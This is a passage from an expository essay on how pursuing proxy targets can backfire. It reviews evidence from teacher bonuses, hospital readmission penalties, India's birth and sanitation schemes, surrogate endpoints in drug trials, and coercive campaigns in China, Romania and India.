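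By the second year, schools in the programme scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the formula that decided the prizes. About two-thirds of that came from getting more pupils to sit the exam. An absent pupil was counted as scoring about 13 marks on average across the seven subjects, and a typical pupil who sat the exam scored 38, so each additional candidate added about 25 marks. The share of pupils sitting the exam rose by 7 percentage points, which raised the average by about 1.8 marks. Pupils who sat the exam also scored about 1.7 marks higher, but they made up only 59 per cent of all pupils, so this raised the average by 1.0 mark.

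Pupils in these schools did no better on a separate exam that carried no rewards and mostly asked them to fill in blanks. The estimates are too rough to show whether results on the two exams differed, but the teachers' behaviour also suggests a narrow response. They offered more exam-preparation sessions but were absent as often as before. Three-quarters of them said they had set more homework, while pupils' reports showed no difference from other schools. The year after the prizes stopped, the schools' advantage on the prize formula was gone. However, the number of dropouts did not rise and scores on the unrewarded exam did not clearly fall, so the problem was more wasted effort than lost learning.

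The results from the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh were much better. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports a trial in 300 rural primary schools, 200 of which offered teachers bonuses for improved scores in maths and language. The average bonus was about 3 per cent of a teacher's annual salary. After two years, pupils in those schools were ahead of pupils in the other 100 by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in language. They also did better in science and social studies, which did not count towards the bonuses. The researchers checked whether the bonuses had increased gaming or the number of pupils leaving school, and found no sign of either.

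The unrewarded subjects may have improved in only one of the two places because teachers there started out doing little. Muralidharan and Sundararaman argue that a bonus can then add more effort than it diverts. A quarter of Indian teachers were absent on a typical day, and fewer than half were teaching. They add that preparing for exams may be close to ordinary good teaching in India, and that frequent testing can help pupils remember even material outside the test. In the two-task model, a bonus on one task does little damage to the other under these conditions.

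Low effort cannot be the whole explanation, because Kenyan teachers missed about one day in five. The design of the schemes probably mattered too. The Indian scheme rewarded improvement by strong and weak pupils alike, and one teacher usually taught a class every subject, so better teaching could raise results in all of them. In Kenya, teachers shared a school-wide prize and had to outdo other schools to win it. In two American trials, in New York and Tennessee, performance pay had no effect on learning, so it may not improve even the results it rewards.

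### What tests miss about teachers and pupils

Science and social studies scores are still test scores, and teachers affect other outcomes too. In *What Do Test Scores Miss?* (2018), Kirabo Jackson studied ninth-graders in North Carolina. He combined absences, suspensions, course grades and whether pupils moved up a grade on time into an index of behaviour, then estimated how much each teacher changed this index and test scores. The two effects were only weakly correlated. Teachers' effect on behaviour was a better predictor of whether pupils finished high school than their effect on test scores. With both measures, Jackson could predict more than twice as much of the variation in teachers' long-run effects as with test scores alone.

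A district that promoted teachers on test results alone would therefore overlook many of those who do most to keep pupils in school, though the teachers it promoted would not necessarily be bad at this. Jackson's result describes existing differences between teachers. It does not show how the same teachers would behave if their pay depended on scores.

The evidence that testing makes pupils unhappy is mixed. Reback, Rockoff and Schwartz (2014), in *Under Pressure*, compared American schools that were close to failing their state's targets with similar schools that would have been safe under another state's rules. The pressure made teachers feel less secure in their jobs but had a neutral or positive effect on pupils' enjoyment of learning. John Jerrim (2021), in *National tests and the wellbeing of primary school pupils*, found little evidence that England's tests at the end of primary school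 were linked to lower wellbeing.

Individual teachers seem to face a trade-off. David Blazar and Cynthia Pollard (2022), in *Challenges and Tradeoffs of "Good" Teaching*, used data from American schools that had assigned teachers to classes at random. The teachers who were best at raising maths scores were often worse at keeping pupils engaged. Hands-on work and well-organised classrooms helped with both, so the trade-off depends partly on how a teacher raises scores.

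### Hospital readmissions

Hospitals in the United States have faced a similar target since October 2012, when Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65, began to cut payments to hospitals whose patients returned too often within 30 days of going home. The penalties first covered heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia, and later reached up to 3 per cent of a hospital's Medicare payments for inpatient stays. An early return can be a sign of careless treatment or a hasty discharge. But some patients need to return, and those who die at home instead are not counted as readmissions.

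Readmissions fell, but by less than the official figures implied. Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019), in *Decreases in Readmissions Credited to Medicare's Program to Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated*, found that about half of the apparent improvement came from new billing standards that let hospitals list more diagnoses for each patient. This made patients look sicker on paper, which lowered the adjusted readmission rate. Hospitals also treated more returning patients without admitting them. Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Hospital revisits within 30 days after discharge*, counted emergency visits and stays "under observation" as well as admissions, and found that total returns had risen.

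Researchers still dispute whether more patients died. In *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Implementation With Readmission and Mortality Outcomes in Heart Failure*, Gupta, Allen and colleagues (2018) compared heart-failure patients before and after the penalties. The share readmitted within 30 days fell from 20.0 to 18.4 per cent, while the share who died rose from 7.2 to 8.6 per cent. In a much larger study of about eight million hospital stays, Wadhera and colleagues (2018) found that deaths in the month after discharge had risen for heart failure and pneumonia but not for heart attacks. The rise was mainly among patients who had not been readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were turning away people who needed care.

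There are good reasons to doubt that explanation. Deaths after discharge from heart failure were already rising before Congress passed the law, and Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018) found no change in that trend when the penalties began. Deaths inside hospitals were falling over the same years, so some patients may have died at home or in a hospice instead of in a hospital. Wadhera and colleagues checked for this by counting deaths within 45 days of admission, wherever they occurred, and found no significant increase beyond the earlier trend for any of the three conditions.

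If hospitals had cut readmissions by denying care, deaths should have risen most where readmissions fell most. Dharmarajan, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Association of Changing Hospital Readmission Rates With Mortality Rates After Hospital Discharge*, found instead that larger reductions in readmissions were weakly correlated with larger reductions in deaths (roughly 0.07 to 0.11). That makes widespread harm unlikely, but the correlations are too weak to be evidence that preventing readmissions saves lives, and they don't rule out harm to some heart-failure patients.

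## Indicators that go with a good outcome but do not cause it

A hospital could prevent readmissions without saving any lives if patients who return early do so mostly because they are very ill. The same can happen with any indicator that people value because it usually accompanies a good outcome. Sometimes both have a common cause, as with books at home and marks at school. In other cases the indicator does help, but only in combination with things that the policy leaves unchanged. In either case, improving the indicator does not improve the outcome, even if nobody falsifies figures or neglects other work.

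### Paying women to give birth in clinics

Simple medical procedures can prevent most deaths during childbirth, so India's government had good reason to want more births in clinics. In 2005 it launched Janani Suraksha Yojana (JSY, "safe motherhood scheme"), which pays women who give birth in a public health facility or an approved private one. In the rural parts of ten states where few women gave birth in such facilities, the payment was 1,400 rupees, or about $31. Andrew and Vera-Hernández (2020), in *Incentivizing Demand for Supply-Constrained Care*, estimate that this was about 28 times a casual labourer's daily wage. They report that the share of births at home in the states where the scheme focused fell from 80 per cent in 2005 to 40 per cent in 2011.

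Researchers disagree about whether fewer babies died. *India's Janani Suraksha Yojana, a conditional cash transfer programme* (Lim, Dandona and colleagues, 2010) matched women who had received the cash with women in the same state who had not, and who were similar in wealth, caste, education and age. Recipients were about 44 percentage points more likely to have given birth in a clinic, and 2.3 fewer of their babies per 1,000 died in the first month. The national rate at the time was about 30 per 1,000.

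Powell-Jackson, Mazumdar and Mills (2015) object in *Financial Incentives in Health* that women received the cash because they gave birth in a clinic, so the matching compared women who had gone to a clinic with women most of whom had given birth at home. The two groups may differ in ways the survey did not record, such as how readily their families seek medical help.

*The impact of India's JSY conditional cash transfer programme* (Carvalho and Rokicki, 2015), a replication of the original study, strengthens this objection, although its conclusion was favourable. Carvalho and Rokicki found a coding error that had dropped 13 per cent of the observations, but correcting it barely changed the national results. The table uses their estimates for three groups of states. The last column divides the number of deaths prevented by the number of extra clinic births.

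| States | Extra clinic births per 1,000 women paid | Change in newborn deaths per 1,000 (95 per cent interval) | Deaths prevented per 1,000 extra clinic births |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-focus | 650 | −1.1 (−3.1 to 1.0) | About 2 |
| North-eastern | 356 | +0.1 (−2.8 to 2.9) | None |
| Other | 76 | −5.0 (−6.7 to −3.3) | About 66 |

Newborn deaths fell most in states where the payments led to few extra clinic births. For those extra births to explain the fall, every 1,000 of them would have had to prevent about 66 deaths, more than twice the number of newborns who die in 1,000 average births. The payments may have helped in other ways, for example by encouraging check-ups during pregnancy. But much of the apparent benefit in those states probably comes from differences between the women who received the cash and those who did not.

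Powell-Jackson and colleagues instead checked whether deaths fell faster in districts where the scheme spread faster. Some districts paid most eligible mothers within a year or two, while others were slow to start. Where more than half of the women giving birth in public clinics received the cash, the share of births in clinics rose by about 8 percentage points. The estimated fall in newborn deaths was 2.7 per 1,000, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero or to rule out a fall of 5.9.

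The two studies therefore differ less in their estimates of the effect's size than in how certain those estimates are. Lim and colleagues also compared districts and found no significant effect on deaths, but they gave more weight to the methods that produced precise estimates. Those methods are precise because they compare a very large number of individual women, but a large sample does not correct for unrecorded differences between the women.

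Andrew and Vera-Hernández suggest that the result was disappointing because the scheme gave clinics no extra money to deal with the extra births. In districts whose hospitals and larger health centres had few beds, doctors and nurses for their population, births per facility rose from 1.9 to 4.8 a day. The share of pregnancies that ended in a stillbirth or a death in the first week rose by 0.9 percentage points, or about a quarter. Better-equipped districts had no such increase, but no reduction either. In the 2024 version of their paper, they add that complicated births were worst affected. Powell-Jackson and colleagues likewise found that most of the extra births took place in smaller health centres, few of which could perform a caesarean or store blood.

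The scheme also affected things it did not pay for. More mothers began breastfeeding within an hour of birth, but the share of children up to date with their vaccinations fell by about 2 percentage points, probably because busy clinics moved staff away from routine work.

### Latrines without healthier children

Few children die of diarrhoea in places where every house has a toilet, but those places usually also have sewers, treated water and well-fed children. *Effectiveness of a rural sanitation programme on diarrhoea, soil-transmitted helminth infection* (Clasen, Boisson and colleagues, 2014) tested the effect of toilets without these other advantages. The study covered 100 villages in the Indian state of Odisha where fewer than a tenth of households had a latrine. The charity WaterAid and local groups promoted and built latrines in a random half of the villages under the government's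 Total Sanitation Campaign.

The share of households with a latrine rose from 9 to 63 per cent in the campaign villages, and from 8 to 12 per cent in the other villages. Yet 8.8 per cent of young children in the campaign villages had diarrhoea in the previous week, compared with 9.1 per cent in the others. Worm infections were also about equally common in both groups. Earlier reviews had suggested that better sanitation reduces diarrhoea by 22 to 36 per cent, but the trial's 95 per cent confidence interval rules out a reduction of more than 17 per cent.

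Many of the new latrines did not work or were not used. Only 38 per cent of households had a working one, and 36 per cent had one that showed signs of current use. Clasen and colleagues think this is the most likely reason for the result, since household water was just as contaminated as in the other villages. A trial in the state of Madhya Pradesh had a similar outcome. According to *The Knowledge Base for Achieving the Sustainable Development Goal Targets*, more people in both places had toilets but many still defecated in the open.

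Lack of use cannot be the whole explanation. *The implications of three major new trials* (Cumming, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) discusses experiments in Bangladesh, Kenya and Zimbabwe in which staff visited families regularly and supplied free soap, chlorine and better latrines. Most families used them, but their children grew no taller than others. Diarrhoea fell by about 40 per cent in Bangladesh and not at all in the other two countries. Extra food and advice on feeding did reduce stunting in Zimbabwe, by 21 per cent, according to *Independent and combined effects of improved water, sanitation, and hygiene*.

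Cumming and colleagues suggest that blocking one route of infection may achieve nothing when germs reach children by several. An invented example shows why. Suppose germs can reach a child through water, food, unwashed hands and neighbours' waste, and that each route has an even chance of infecting the child in a given month, independently of the others. With n routes open, the chance of infection is:

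chance of infection = 1 − 0.5ⁿ

| Routes blocked | Chance of infection in a month |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94 per cent |
| 1 | 88 per cent |
| 2 | 75 per cent |
| 3 | 50 per cent |
| 4 | 0 per cent |

Blocking the first route lowers the risk by 6 points and blocking the last lowers it by 50, although the routes are equally dangerous. Comparing rich and poor countries mostly means comparing places that have blocked every route with places that have blocked none, so it greatly overstates the effect of a latrine alone. London's history is consistent with this. Its water reforms began in the 1840s, but Cumming and colleagues note that infant deaths from diarrhoea were still rising there in 1900.

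India's next campaign may have come closer to blocking the routes together. Chakrabarti, Gune and colleagues report in *Comprehensive sanitation in India* that it built 100 million toilets between 2014 and 2020, and that open defecation fell from 60 to 19 per cent in its first five years. They found lower infant mortality where it built more toilets, and estimated that the toilets helped prevent 60,000 to 70,000 infant deaths a year (The Week, *Swachh Bharat Mission's toilets helped slash infant deaths by 60-70k a year*, 2024). This was not an experiment, and districts that built toilets quickly may also have improved their clinics and roads. But a randomised trial described in *Addressing information and credit barriers to making India open defecation free* also reduced open defecation in rural India, and children's weight improved.

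Even a latrine that prevents no illness gives people privacy and saves them a walk to the fields at night. The Odisha campaign may have been worthwhile for those reasons, but it did not produce the health gains people expected.

### More schooling without much more learning

Schooling is more closely tied to its intended outcome, learning, since few children learn to read without it. The second of the United Nations' Millennium Development Goals, adopted in 2000, was for every child to complete primary school by 2015. The goal carried no penalties, but donors and governments judged progress mainly by enrolment and completion. Primary enrolment in developing regions rose from 83 per cent in 2000 to 91 per cent in 2015, according to the United Nations' final report on the goals (2015).

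Learning improved much less. *Measuring Human Capital Using Global Learning Data* (Angrist, Djankov and colleagues, 2021) put test results from 164 countries on a common scale, using countries that had taken more than one test to convert scores between tests. It found limited progress in learning between 2000 and 2017, although enrolment had risen. In Tanzania, household surveys confirmed the huge rise in enrolment after fees ended, but the education group Uwezo (2011) found that only about three in ten third-year pupils could read a simple story in Swahili.

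Part of the stagnation comes from a change in who attends school. Suppose that 60 of a village's 100 children go to school and 30 of them learn to read. The school then admits 30 more from poorer homes, and 10 of those learn to read. The share of pupils who can read falls from 50 to 44 per cent, even though the village has 10 more readers. Test scores can therefore stay flat during a rapid expansion while more children learn to read.

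This cannot explain rural India, where enrolment was already above 95 per cent by 2010. The Annual Status of Education Report's household surveys found that about half of fifth-year pupils could read a second-year text in 2010, and slightly fewer could in 2014. Pritchett argues in *The Rebirth of Education* (2013) that many school systems meet their enrolment targets while children learn very little each year. Teachers follow the official curriculum, and pupils who miss the basics early never catch up.

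If that is right, teaching pupils what they missed should help without more time in school. *From Proof of Concept to Scalable Policies* (Banerjee, Banerji and colleagues, 2017) describes short camps in Uttar Pradesh that grouped pupils by what they could already do. The camps raised test scores by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, a very large effect for an education programme. The schools already had pupils and teachers, and the camps added lessons that matched what pupils knew.

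In the earlier *Where Has All the Education Gone?* (2001), Pritchett similarly found that countries whose workers gained more years of schooling did not have faster growth in output per worker. Krueger and Lindahl reply in *Education for Growth* (2001) that errors in the schooling data hide much of the relation between schooling and growth. Their objection makes Pritchett's result weaker evidence than the reading tests.

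### Drugs that improved a reading and raised deaths

Doctors often judge a treatment by a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory or clinical measurement used in place of survival or how healthy patients feel. Medicine has the clearest evidence on such proxies because researchers can randomly assign thousands of patients to treatments and count deaths, which are hard to misreport.

The table gives results from five large trials. CAST tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, and ACCORD tested intensive lowering of blood sugar. ILLUMINATE tested torcetrapib, which raises HDL ("good") cholesterol. SPRINT tested a lower target for blood pressure, and 4S tested a drug that lowers LDL ("bad") cholesterol.

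| Trial | Patients, treated group | Deaths | Patients, comparison group | Deaths | Typical follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | 755 | 63 | 743 | 26 | 10 months |
| ACCORD | 5,128 | 257 | 5,123 | 203 | 3.5 years |
| ILLUMINATE | 7,533 | 93 | 7,534 | 59 | 1.5 years |
| SPRINT | 4,678 | 155 | 4,683 | 210 | 3.3 years |
| 4S | 2,221 | 182 | 2,223 | 256 | 5.4 years |

People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their heart often produces extra beats. In the 1980s many doctors therefore prescribed drugs to suppress these beats. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reports results from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which tested this practice. The researchers first gave the drugs to everyone, kept only the patients whose extra beats the drugs suppressed, and randomly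 assigned them to a drug or a placebo. Even so, 8.3 per cent of patients on the drugs died, compared with 3.5 per cent on the placebo.

Extra beats are partly a sign of damaged heart muscle, which the drugs did not repair. The drugs also slow electrical signals in the heart, and in a scarred heart this can start a fatal rhythm. A doctor treating one patient at a time could hardly have noticed this harm, because the extra beats disappeared and, when a patient died, the earlier heart attack seemed to explain the death.

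Among people with type 2 diabetes, those with higher blood sugar have more heart attacks. Doctors measure average blood sugar over recent months as a percentage called HbA1c. *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* (ACCORD Study Group, 2008) compared a target below 6 per cent with a target of 7 to 7.9 per cent. The two groups reached about 6.4 and 7.5 per cent. Patients with the lower target had fewer non-fatal heart attacks, but 22 per cent more of them died, and the researchers stopped the intensive treatment early.

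Riddle, Ambrosius and colleagues (2010), in *Epidemiologic Relationships Between A1C and All-Cause Mortality*, found that even in the intensive group, which the treatment harmed, patients with lower average blood sugar were less likely to die. The extra deaths occurred among those whose HbA1c stayed above 7 per cent despite the treatment. A hospital that looked only at its own intensively treated patients would have seen the expected relation between lower blood sugar and survival, and might have tried to lower blood sugar even more aggressively.

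Nobody has established why more patients died. Dangerously low blood sugar was about three times as common in the intensive group, but it does not clearly account for the deaths. Chance may have contributed, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase in deaths runs from 1 to 46 per cent. A similar trial, ADVANCE (2008), lowered blood sugar more gradually in about 11,000 patients and found no increase in deaths. ACCORD is therefore good evidence against its way of reaching a very low target, but weaker evidence about the effects of low blood sugar itself.

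In *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007) report that torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol by 72 per cent and lowered LDL cholesterol by 25 per cent, but deaths rose by more than half. The drug also raised blood pressure, which might have hidden a benefit from higher HDL. In *Effects of Dalcetrapib in Patients with a Recent Acute Coronary Syndrome*, Schwartz, Olsson and colleagues (2012) tested a related drug that had much less effect on blood pressure. It raised HDL by roughly a third but did not reduce heart attacks or deaths. Slim people who exercise tend to have high HDL, and their habits probably explain much of its correlation with healthy hearts.

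### Readings that predicted survival

Lowering blood pressure has a much better record of reducing deaths. In the SPRINT trial, reported in *A Randomized Trial of Intensive versus Standard Blood-Pressure Control* (SPRINT Research Group, 2015), doctors aimed for a systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers) below 120 instead of below 140, and deaths fell by about a quarter. *Blood Pressure Lowering for Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease and Death* (Ettehad, Emdin and colleagues, 2016) combined 123 trials with more than 600,000 participants. Lowering systolic pressure by 10 points reduced deaths by 13 per cent and strokes by 27 per cent.

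High blood pressure damages arteries directly. Drugs that lower it in different ways all tend to prevent strokes, and they are unlikely to all share some other protective effect. Several kinds of drug that lower LDL cholesterol also have similar benefits for the heart. But even good surrogates have limits. ACCORD tested the same target of 120 in about 4,700 of its diabetic patients, and those assigned to it had fewer strokes but were no less likely to die.

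Researchers test whether a surrogate is reliable by comparing many trials, because a correlation across patients does not show whether the treatments that improved the surrogate most also saved the most lives. *The Strength of Association Between Surrogate End Points and Survival in Oncology* (Prasad, Kim and colleagues, 2015) reviews 65 such comparisons for cancer, where a common surrogate is the time before a tumour grows. The correlation was 0.7 or less in about half of them and at least 0.85 in fewer than a quarter.

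*Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (Wallach, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) examined 37 surrogates that the American drug regulator accepts for other diseases. For 22 of them, it found no suitable analysis that combined several trials to compare the surrogate with the clinical outcome. Regulators often approve drugs based on surrogates whose link with survival is weak or unknown. Neither review shows that most surrogates are misleading, though, because a weak correlation can also result from having few trials, or from patients switching to another drug when the first one fails.

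### What could have been known beforehand

Some of these failures were foreseeable. Andrew and Vera-Hernández cite an official survey of Indian health facilities from 2003, two years before the government began paying women to use them. In the areas the scheme would focus on, only 41 per cent of districts had enough doctors in their hospitals and larger health centres, and 17 per cent had enough nurses and midwives. Planners who compared these figures with the number of births they hoped to attract could have predicted overcrowding, though probably not that more babies would die.

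The evidence for latrines also came from different conditions. *The Effect of India's Total Sanitation Campaign on Defecation Behaviors*, the report of the Madhya Pradesh trial, notes that most earlier research was on urban sewers. Many of the studies behind the hopeful reviews also combined sanitation with cleaner water or handwashing. These studies gave little reason to expect as much benefit from latrines alone in a village.

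The drug trials were harder to predict. Doctors knew that the drugs in CAST could provoke dangerous rhythms in some patients, and earlier trials of torcetrapib had recorded a rise in blood pressure. Nobody could tell from these warnings whether the harm would outweigh the benefit. CAST's planners were so confident of a benefit that they first designed its statistical test to detect only an improvement.

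Genetic studies can now partly test whether an indicator causes an outcome before anyone takes a drug. People inherit variants that raise or lower an indicator for life, largely regardless of their habits, so the variants act somewhat like random assignment. Voight, Peloso and colleagues (2012), in *Plasma HDL Cholesterol and Risk of Myocardial Infarction*, studied a variant that raises HDL. If HDL protected against heart attacks, carriers should have had about 13 per cent fewer of them, but they had about as many as everyone else. Variants that raise LDL did increase the risk. The study appeared six years after the torcetrapib trial ended, but the same method can now screen other drug targets.

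No such shortcut exists for clinics, toilets or schools. But a national programme usually takes years to spread, so a government can still learn a lot by choosing at random which districts start first. The Odisha trial used this approach with villages, and the comparison villages were due to receive their latrines after the researchers had finished collecting data.

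## Campaigns that met one target at a heavy cost to other goods

Indian women could refuse the payment for giving birth in a clinic, and families in Odisha could leave their new latrines unused. Governments have come closest to extreme optimisation when they pushed a target without leaving people that choice. In these campaigns they set national quotas, punished officials who missed them, and used police, fines or control over food to make everyone else comply.

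### Grain and famine in China

In 1958 Mao Zedong's government launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to turn China into an industrial power within a few years. Peasants had to join communes, which stored all the grain and served all the meals. The government took part of each harvest to feed the cities and pay for foreign machinery. It judged local officials by how much grain they reported and delivered.

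*Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how officials competed to announce record harvests. In June 1958 a commune in Henan claimed a wheat yield of about 15 tonnes per hectare. By September, officials in Guangdong were claiming a rice yield of about 450 tonnes per hectare, which is physically impossible. All 22 provinces in the study exaggerated their output that year, by 13 to 308 per cent. Mao and other leaders worried about what to do with the supposed surplus, and the area sown with grain fell from 134 million hectares in 1957 to 116 million in 1959.

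The table shows what happened to the real harvest in 19 provinces, using figures from *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015). The last column shows the food left in the countryside after the government took its share.

| Year | Grain harvest (million tonnes) | Share taken by the government | Calories left per rural person per day |
|---|---|---|---|
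| 1957 | 133 | 15 per cent | 2,802 |
| 1958 | 142 | 19 per cent | 2,842 |
| 1959 | 123 | 24 per cent | 2,329 |
| 1960 | 106 | 19 per cent | 2,168 |
| 1961 | 101 | 16 per cent | 2,080 |
| 1962 | 115 | 15 per cent | 2,301 |

Between 16.5 and 45 million people died from 1959 to 1961, nearly all of them in the countryside. Yet the average in the last column never fell below 1,871 calories, which Meng and colleagues estimate was enough for heavy work and healthy children, so the food must have been distributed very unevenly. Death rates had no clear relation to a province's grain output per person in normal years, but during the famine they were higher in provinces that grew more per person.

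Meng and colleagues explain this by the way the government set each region's quota, which it fixed before the harvest based on production two or more years earlier. It took a larger share from productive regions. In their example, two regions each need 100 tonnes of food. One normally grows 250 tonnes and has a quota of 106, while the other grows 170 and has a quota of 29, so they keep 144 and 141 tonnes. If both harvests fall by a fifth, to 200 and 136 tonnes, the quotas stay the same. The more productive region is left with 94 tonnes, too little to live on, and the less productive one with 107.

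They estimate that these rigid quotas account for 32 to 43 per cent of the deaths. The rest had other causes, including the collapse of the harvest. Li and Yang, in *The Great Leap Forward*, attribute 61 per cent of the fall in output to government policies that moved resources out of farming and took too much grain from peasants.

Another cause was the killing of sparrows. In 1958 the government ordered people to exterminate four pests: rats, flies, mosquitoes and sparrows. Sparrows eat grain, but they feed their young mainly on insects, and Chinese biologists warned that killing them would bring plagues of insect pests. People killed about two billion sparrows in two years. *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares counties whose habitat suited sparrows with counties that had few. Harvests had been similar before the campaign, but afterwards rice and wheat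 yields fell further where sparrows had been common. The study attributes about a fifth of the national fall in crop yields and nearly two million deaths to the campaign. The government had expected killing sparrows to increase harvests, and the counties that lost most faced higher grain quotas.

Mao took sparrows off the pest list in 1960. The government began to respond to the famine that summer, and in 1961 it sent large amounts of grain to the countryside and started importing food. It kept the quota system for decades but took a much smaller share of the harvest.

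### Births in Romania

By the mid-1960s, Romanian doctors were performing 1.1 million abortions a year, about four for every birth, because modern contraceptives were hard to get. In October 1966 the country's new leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, banned abortion for most women in order to raise the birth rate. To enforce the ban, the state required women to undergo gynaecological examinations, charged extra tax to couples without a child after two years of marriage, and had the security police investigate suspected abortions (Köksal, Balbo and Billari, 2026, *Abortion Ban and the Next Generation's Family Formation Decisions*).

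*The remarkable story of Romanian women's struggle to manage their fertility*, by Horga, Gerdts and Potts, reports that the target, the total fertility rate, rose from 1.9 to 3.6 within about a year. This rate is the number of children a woman would have if current birth rates at each age held throughout her life. It then fell as women found illegal abortions and contraceptives, reaching 2.9 in 1970 and 2.2 in the early 1980s. The early rise may overstate the effect on family size, because the rate also jumps when women have the same number of children sooner. Marginal Revolution's *Can government coerce women into having more babies?* (2026) quotes an argument that the spike may be a poor guide to how many children Romanian women had over their lifetimes.

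Maternal deaths rose from 85 per 100,000 births in 1965 to 169 in 1989, while falling steeply in the rest of Europe. Unsafe abortions caused 147 of those 169 deaths, and deaths from other complications continued to decline. People often put the total killed at about 10,000 women. Our World in Data's *The human cost of unsafe abortions* (2026) found no solid original source for that number, but a rough calculation from births and death rates gave about 9,500. Unofficial estimates suggest that parents abandoned 150,000 to 200,000 children or left them in institutions.

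*The Impact of an Abortion Ban on Socioeconomic Outcomes of Children* (Pop-Eleches, 2006) found that children born just after the ban did significantly worse than those born just before it, after allowing for crowded schools and the change in which families were having children. Without those adjustments, the children born after the ban had more schooling and better jobs on average, because educated women in cities had been the most likely to have abortions and the ban added more children to families like theirs. An official who tracked only average schooling would have concluded that a higher birth rate was good for children.

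The new government repealed the ban within days of Ceaușescu's overthrow in December 1989, and a year later maternal deaths had halved. Fertility fell to 1.8 children per woman in 1990 and about 1.4 by 1993, so 23 years of pressure had not made Romanians want larger families.

### Sterilisation in India

India's government had promoted smaller families since the 1950s, but it pushed much harder after Indira Gandhi declared a national emergency in June 1975, jailed opponents and censored the press. States gave officials, teachers and police officers sterilisation quotas, and some withheld pay from those who fell short. Couples with several children could lose access to government housing, loans or licences unless one partner was sterilised. In some places police rounded up men to be sterilised.

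Doctors in India performed 1.7 million sterilisations in September 1976, about as many as in an average year of the previous decade. The campaign sterilised more than eight million people, most of them by vasectomy. Its effect on births is less clear, because an operation on an elderly man counted as much towards a quota as one on a newlywed. An official inquiry, the Shah Commission, later received reports of more than 1,700 deaths following sterilisations and of unmarried men being sterilised.

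Gandhi called an election for March 1977 and lost it, partly because of anger over the campaign. Sterilisations fell below one million the following year, and later governments stressed voluntary methods, mostly for women.

The campaign also harmed a health service unrelated to family size. *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations* (Pelras and Renk 2023; earlier version 2022) compares districts with larger and smaller increases in sterilisations, allowing for lasting differences between mothers and between villages. Where the increase was larger, mothers became substantially less likely to use health services afterwards, especially vaccination. The evidence points to lost trust, not to a shortage of clinics or to parents caring less about their children. Nobody diverted money or vaccine from children to sterilise their fathers, so a ministry could not have predicted the damage by checking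 its budgets.

### One child per family in China

China's fertility rate was already falling fast when the one-child policy began around 1980. It had dropped from about 6 births per woman to 2.75 during the 1970s, alongside a campaign for later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children. Under the new policy, most urban couples could have only one child, while many rural couples could have a second if the first was a girl. Officials fined families, dismissed parents from state jobs and, especially during campaigns such as the one in 1983, forced women to have abortions or sterilisations.

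Demographers disagree bitterly about how much the policy reduced births. The government claimed to have prevented 400 million. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (2015) rejects that number and points out that up to three-quarters of the fall in fertility since 1970 came before the policy. Fertility had already fallen from 6 to 2.75 births per woman by then, which is about 72 per cent of the fall from 6 to 1.5, roughly where it later settled. But the essay also describes the programme of the 1970s as coercive, so the early fall was not necessarily voluntary.

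In a 2017 paper, the American demographer Goodkind defended an estimate close to the official one. He compared China with countries that reached similar incomes and argued that its very low fertility came two or three decades too early, and that most mothers would have had two children without penalties. Hvistendahl (2017) reported in *Analysis of China's one-child policy sparks uproar* that the paper caused such anger that some demographers wanted the journal to withdraw it.

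Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng (2019), in *Assessing the impact of the "one-child policy" in China*, tried to make the choice of comparison less arbitrary by building a "synthetic China", a weighted average of other countries whose fertility had followed China's before the restrictions. They concluded that the campaign of the 1970s had a large effect and that the one-child policy added little. The method still depends on finding countries that resemble China, and no other country had experienced both the Great Leap Forward and a decade of birth quotas. The one-child policy probably did prevent many births, but far fewer than the official number.

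The policy could have done serious harm even if it had little effect on average births. If some couples would have stopped at one child anyway and officials forced others to stop, the average may hardly change, but the women forced to stop lose a child they wanted.

The clearest damage from China's one-child policy was to the balance of boys and girls. About 106 boys are normally born for every 100 girls. In China's censuses the ratio was about 108 in 1982 and 118 in 2010. Parents who wanted a son and could have only one or two children used ultrasound scans and abortion to avoid having a daughter. Li, Yi and Zhang (2011), in *Estimating the Effects of the One-Child Policy on the Sex Ratio Imbalance in China*, compared the Han majority with ethnic minorities, who faced looser limits. They attributed nearly all of the ratio's increase in the 1980s, and a little over half of its increase in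 the 1990s, to the policy. Some of the missing girls were alive but unregistered, since parents and village officials had reasons to hide a birth. South Korea's ratio also reached about 116 in 1990 without any legal limit on births, so the policy worsened the effects of an existing preference for sons.

The government allowed all couples two children from 2016 and three from 2021, but births continued to fall.

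### Strength, coercion, bad theory or silence

All these governments pushed hard, but the strength of the push probably doesn't explain the harm by itself. During the Great Leap Forward, the same officials mobilised the same people to kill rats, flies, mosquitoes and sparrows, but only the sparrow campaign is known to have caused a disaster. That campaign was based on a mistaken theory, because sparrows protected the harvest it was meant to increase.

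Meng and colleagues also measured how zealously each province pursued the Great Leap, for example by how many people ate in communal dining halls. Zeal explained very little of the difference in death rates between provinces, while productivity, which determined how far a province's quota could overshoot its harvest, explained much more. Some researchers give politics a larger role. An influential 2011 article argued that ambitious provincial leaders took more grain to win promotion. In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2023), the editors of the American Political Science Review warned that errors may have made the article's core findings unreliable. Kung, who co-wrote the article, had already retested the idea in *The Emperor Strikes Back* (2014). He compared leaders ranked just above and just below the line for full membership of the party's Central Committee, and again concluded that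 career incentives affected how much grain they took.

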